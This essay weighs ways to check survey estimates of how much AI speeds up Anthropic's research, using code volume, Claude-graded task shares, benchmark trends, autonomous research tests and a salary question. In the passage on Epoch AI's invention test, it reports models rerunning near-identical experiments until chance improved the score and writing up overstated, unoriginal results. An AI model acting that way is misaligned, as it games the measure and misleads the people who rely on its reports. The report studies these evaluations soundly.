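If AI makes a company's research staff four times as productive, they should be finishing more work, and the company's models should be improving faster. Company records and outside tests can therefore provide evidence against a survey answer. Randomized trials are the cleanest check but cover only a few chosen tasks, so designers also need rougher measures of the whole company.

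None of these measures gives a multiplier directly, so the designer has to work out what else would be true if the survey answer were right, and then judge whether that is plausible.

### Inferring productivity from code

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out researchers' productivity from Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per person as before. He treated code and other work as the two inputs to research, and combined them with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

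U = M^β × N^(1−β)

- U is the serial labor multiplier.
- M is how many times as much code people produce.
- N is how many times as much other work they do.
- β is the share of their time that coding took before AI.

Kwa assumed that AI does not help with other work, so N is 1, and that coding took half of people's time. The multiplier is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says he is quite unsure of it. The same 8x would give a multiplier of 2x if coding took a third of the time and 4x if it took two thirds.

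The answer depends much less on how well code can replace other work. Kwa tested this with the CES function, in which σ now measures how easily code replaces other research work, not how easily labor replaces compute. If g is how many times faster people write code, then:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Suppose code is a poor replacement for other work (σ = 0.5). Once coding is fast, people move their hours to the work that now holds them up, and coding falls from 50% of their time to 17%. To still produce 8 times as much code, they must write it about 23 times as fast. That frees many hours for other work, and the multiplier is 2.75x. If code is a good replacement (σ = 2), coding rises to 83% of their time. They then need to write code only 4.8 times as fast to produce 8 times as much, and the multiplier is 2.91x.

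The two results are so close partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4, and the 8x happens to be near that value.

### How the true figure could be below 2x

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He names three ways this could fail.

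AI may write wordier code. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by the central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4x. Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, gives 2.33x to 2.66x for the full 8x and 1.84x to 2.08x after the correction for wordiness. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the baseline across three quarters when AI was already writing most of it, so a switch from human to AI style cannot explain most of the rise.

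People may also write code that is barely useful. Kwa argues that such code should still be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that takes equally long to write by hand, because most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on it and they choose to spend an hour on it rather than on core work. Some of the new code is clearly worth more. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a human four years. But the errors were in the interface through which software connects to Anthropic's models, so the fixes may have helped reliability more than research.

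The assumption about time fails if people spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and people like it so much that they raise its share of the week from 50% to 80%. They produce 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code, but their other work falls to 0.2/0.5 = 40% of what it was. Under Cobb-Douglas, their research output is (8 × 0.4)^0.5 = 1.8 times what it was before AI. If they had kept the old division of time, they would have produced less code but 2.2 times as much research as before AI.

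Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2x, and gives 2.5x as a central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepted that 2x was plausible but thought Kwa was concluding too much from a single metric. Rush reasoned that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold. The formula then gives 1.6x.

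Even with this uncertainty, code volume can be a useful test of a survey. In March 2026, the median respondent in Anthropic's poll reported about 4x. Code per person that quarter was 5.8 times the baseline, which by itself implies 2.4x. For both to be right, N must be 4²/5.8, or about 2.8, meaning that people also get through 2.8 times as much thinking, writing and analysis. A designer can ask respondents how much more of this work they get through. If they say 1.3 times, that answer and the code figure together imply about 2.7x, and the 4x is probably too high.

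### When 8 becomes 45

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, reports that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's formula converts this to 45^0.5, or about 6.7x. By the same formula, researchers would have become 2.4 times as productive in a single quarter.

The 8x and 45x figures may not count the same code. The 8x is for lines *merged* into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic used a wider count when it said that Claude wrote 90% or more of its code, "including scripts and experimental code". For merged code alone, Claude's share was just over 80% in May. The filing puts Claude's share at over 90% in September, which could mean that it uses the wider count or that Claude's share of merged code had grown. The jump to 45x is also suspiciously large. Code per person had grown 2.3-fold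 and then 1.4-fold in the two previous quarters, and would have had to grow 5.6-fold in this one. Until Anthropic publishes both counts for the same quarter, it isn't safe to treat 45x as the next point in the same series.

Even if the counts match, the formula has a different problem, because the lucky cancellation no longer occurs at 45x. The table applies Kwa's equations to both figures, with β = 0.5.

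| σ | Multiplier at 8x code | Multiplier at 45x code | Time spent coding at 45x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 3.7x | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80x | 4.9x | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 6.7x | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86x | 9.6x | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91x | 12.2x | 96% |

So 45x is compatible with almost any value from 4x to 12x. 12x matches what Anthropic's staff informally reported in October, but it requires them to spend nearly all their time coding, while 4x requires them to write code 550 times as fast as by hand.

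The last column suggests a remedy, which is to survey staff about how they divide their time. Kwa points out that such data would determine σ. Staff can answer "What share of your working hours last week went into writing, directing or checking code?" much more easily than a question about a world without AI. If the answer is about 20%, the table gives roughly 5x.

Even then, 5x would be an upper estimate, since the objections about wordy and useless code get stronger as code becomes easier to produce. Under Greenblatt's central assumptions, a 6.7x labor multiplier makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. AI's effect is smaller in METR's November assessment, at about 1.7x to 1.8x, though with wide uncertainty. Counting lines of code worked tolerably at 8x, but at 45x the count is no longer a good measure of research.

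### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task reached full autonomy,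 but AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

These shares are compatible with very different multipliers. If the 26% is a share of people's time before AI, and those tasks now take them no time, that alone gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or 1.35x. To reach 4x, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about three times as fast, which the grades neither support nor rule out. The 26% could be evidence against a respondent's claim that AI only completes lines of code, or that it already runs the research.

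Using Claude as the grader is another weakness. An AI agent's work leaves a long written record, while a researcher's ten minutes of thought may leave none, so a model that reads the records could give AI too much credit. Anthropic checked for bias when it used Claude as a judge in a different test, which compared researchers' next steps with steps that models suggested. When the researcher had gone wrong, the judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a Claude judge does not always side with the model, but this doesn't show that it grades tasks as people would. Anthropic could have staff grade a random 200 of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades, and publish how often the two sets of grades agree.

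### The capability trend line

Benchmark scores relate more directly to the safety threshold, since they show how fast the models themselves improve. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

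The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7x, and that adding models Anthropic had not released raised it to 1.9x. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of the measured acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

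A steeper trend line also does not show what caused the acceleration. Anthropic's main reasons in April for not attributing it to AI were its researchers' own accounts of the gains and its staff survey. Both are self-reports, so the trend line is a less independent check on staff beliefs than it looks. METR's later estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is also a judgment, based partly on interviews. One researcher told METR that people now try far more ideas because they no longer need a day or two to implement each one. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

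METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but more compute for experiments could explain some of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If AI doubles effective labor and the company also doubles its experiment compute, methods improve twice as fast under Greenblatt's exponents, compared with 1.46 times as fast if compute stays the same. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see how it actually divided its chips.

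The trend line can still rule out some combinations of beliefs. If the staff's informal estimate of 12x were correct and labor's elasticity were 0.7, overall progress would be about 4.1 times as fast as without AI. But the trend is only 1.9 times as steep as before, so progress without AI would have to have fallen to less than half its old pace, even though the company had more staff and chips. Either the 12x or the elasticity is probably too high. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same 12x implies only 1.7x, which is consistent with the trend.

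Anthropic's public August report put the speedup below 2x, but the private version, which Brinsa quotes, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In a securities filing that Cotra was quoting by early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" its doubling threshold, and on November 10 it declared the threshold met. This is evidence against a staff survey that finds hardly any effect. It does not favor an estimate of 4x over one of 12x, because either can produce a doubling under some plausible elasticity.

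### Testing AI on research by itself

Some tests involve no human researcher. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world speedups, because they depend on how slow the starting code was. The test also gives the model a goal, and AI performs best when someone else has set the goal.

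In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder skill, inventing a training method as good as a recently published one that the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

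Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Its version also slowed training, and at equal running time that share fell to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results' success and originality. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of its result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

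This result is good evidence against a respondent's claim that AI can replace the company's researchers, but poor evidence against a reported 4x gain, since a person who supplies the idea and checks the results may still save most of a week. The test covers only one invention, and the models tested without prior knowledge of the answer were no longer the newest when Epoch AI published. Anthropic got a very different result in April, when Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

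The inflated write-ups can also distort survey answers. Someone who has just read an agent's report of a successful experiment may count the result as a gain before discovering that it does not hold up. A designer can ask respondents to count only results that they or a colleague have checked.

### What people would give up to keep AI

METR asked a question about salary to gauge value without having anyone estimate it. If people's pay matched the value they deliver, the median answer of 29% of a month's pay would mean they could deliver 71% as much value without AI, an uplift of 1/0.71, or 1.4x. That happens to equal the lowest of METR's three medians for value.

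The agreement means little, because an employee on a fixed salary loses no pay next month by producing less. Someone with a real 3x gain might therefore refuse to give up any pay, while someone with no gain might give some up to avoid tedious work or out of fear of falling behind colleagues. The respondents who offered more than their entire wage were probably not picturing an actual deduction. The answers are also self-reports, though about a choice instead of a counterfactual.

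Asking people how much pay they would give up to keep AI is, for now, most useful for checking individual answers. If someone reports a 10x gain in value but would not give up 2% of their pay to keep AI, an interviewer should ask why. This measure would become real evidence if METR carried out its idea of paying people to go without AI for a month.

### What each measure can contradict

| Measure | What it records | Likely bias | Survey answer it could contradict |
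|---|---|---|---|
| Code volume | Lines of code per person | Too high if code is wordier or less useful, too low if AI also helps with other work | A labor multiplier that requires an implausible gain in work other than coding |
| Share of work led by AI | Claude's grades of tasks in company records | Probably too high, because human thinking leaves few records | "AI hardly contributes" or "AI runs the research" |
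| Capability trend line | Benchmark scores of successive models | Too high if staff or chips also grew faster, too low if ideas are getting harder to find | An overall progress multiplier far above 2x, or close to 1x |
| Anthropic's code-speed test | AI's results on one task with a fixed goal | Too high as a guide to research in general | "AI cannot run experiments without help" |
| Epoch AI's invention test | AI's results on one open-ended problem | Too low as a guide to people working with AI | "AI can replace our researchers" |
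| Salary question | What people say they would give up | Unclear, because employers receive most of the gain and some people simply enjoy using AI | One person's very large gain in value, if they would give up almost nothing |
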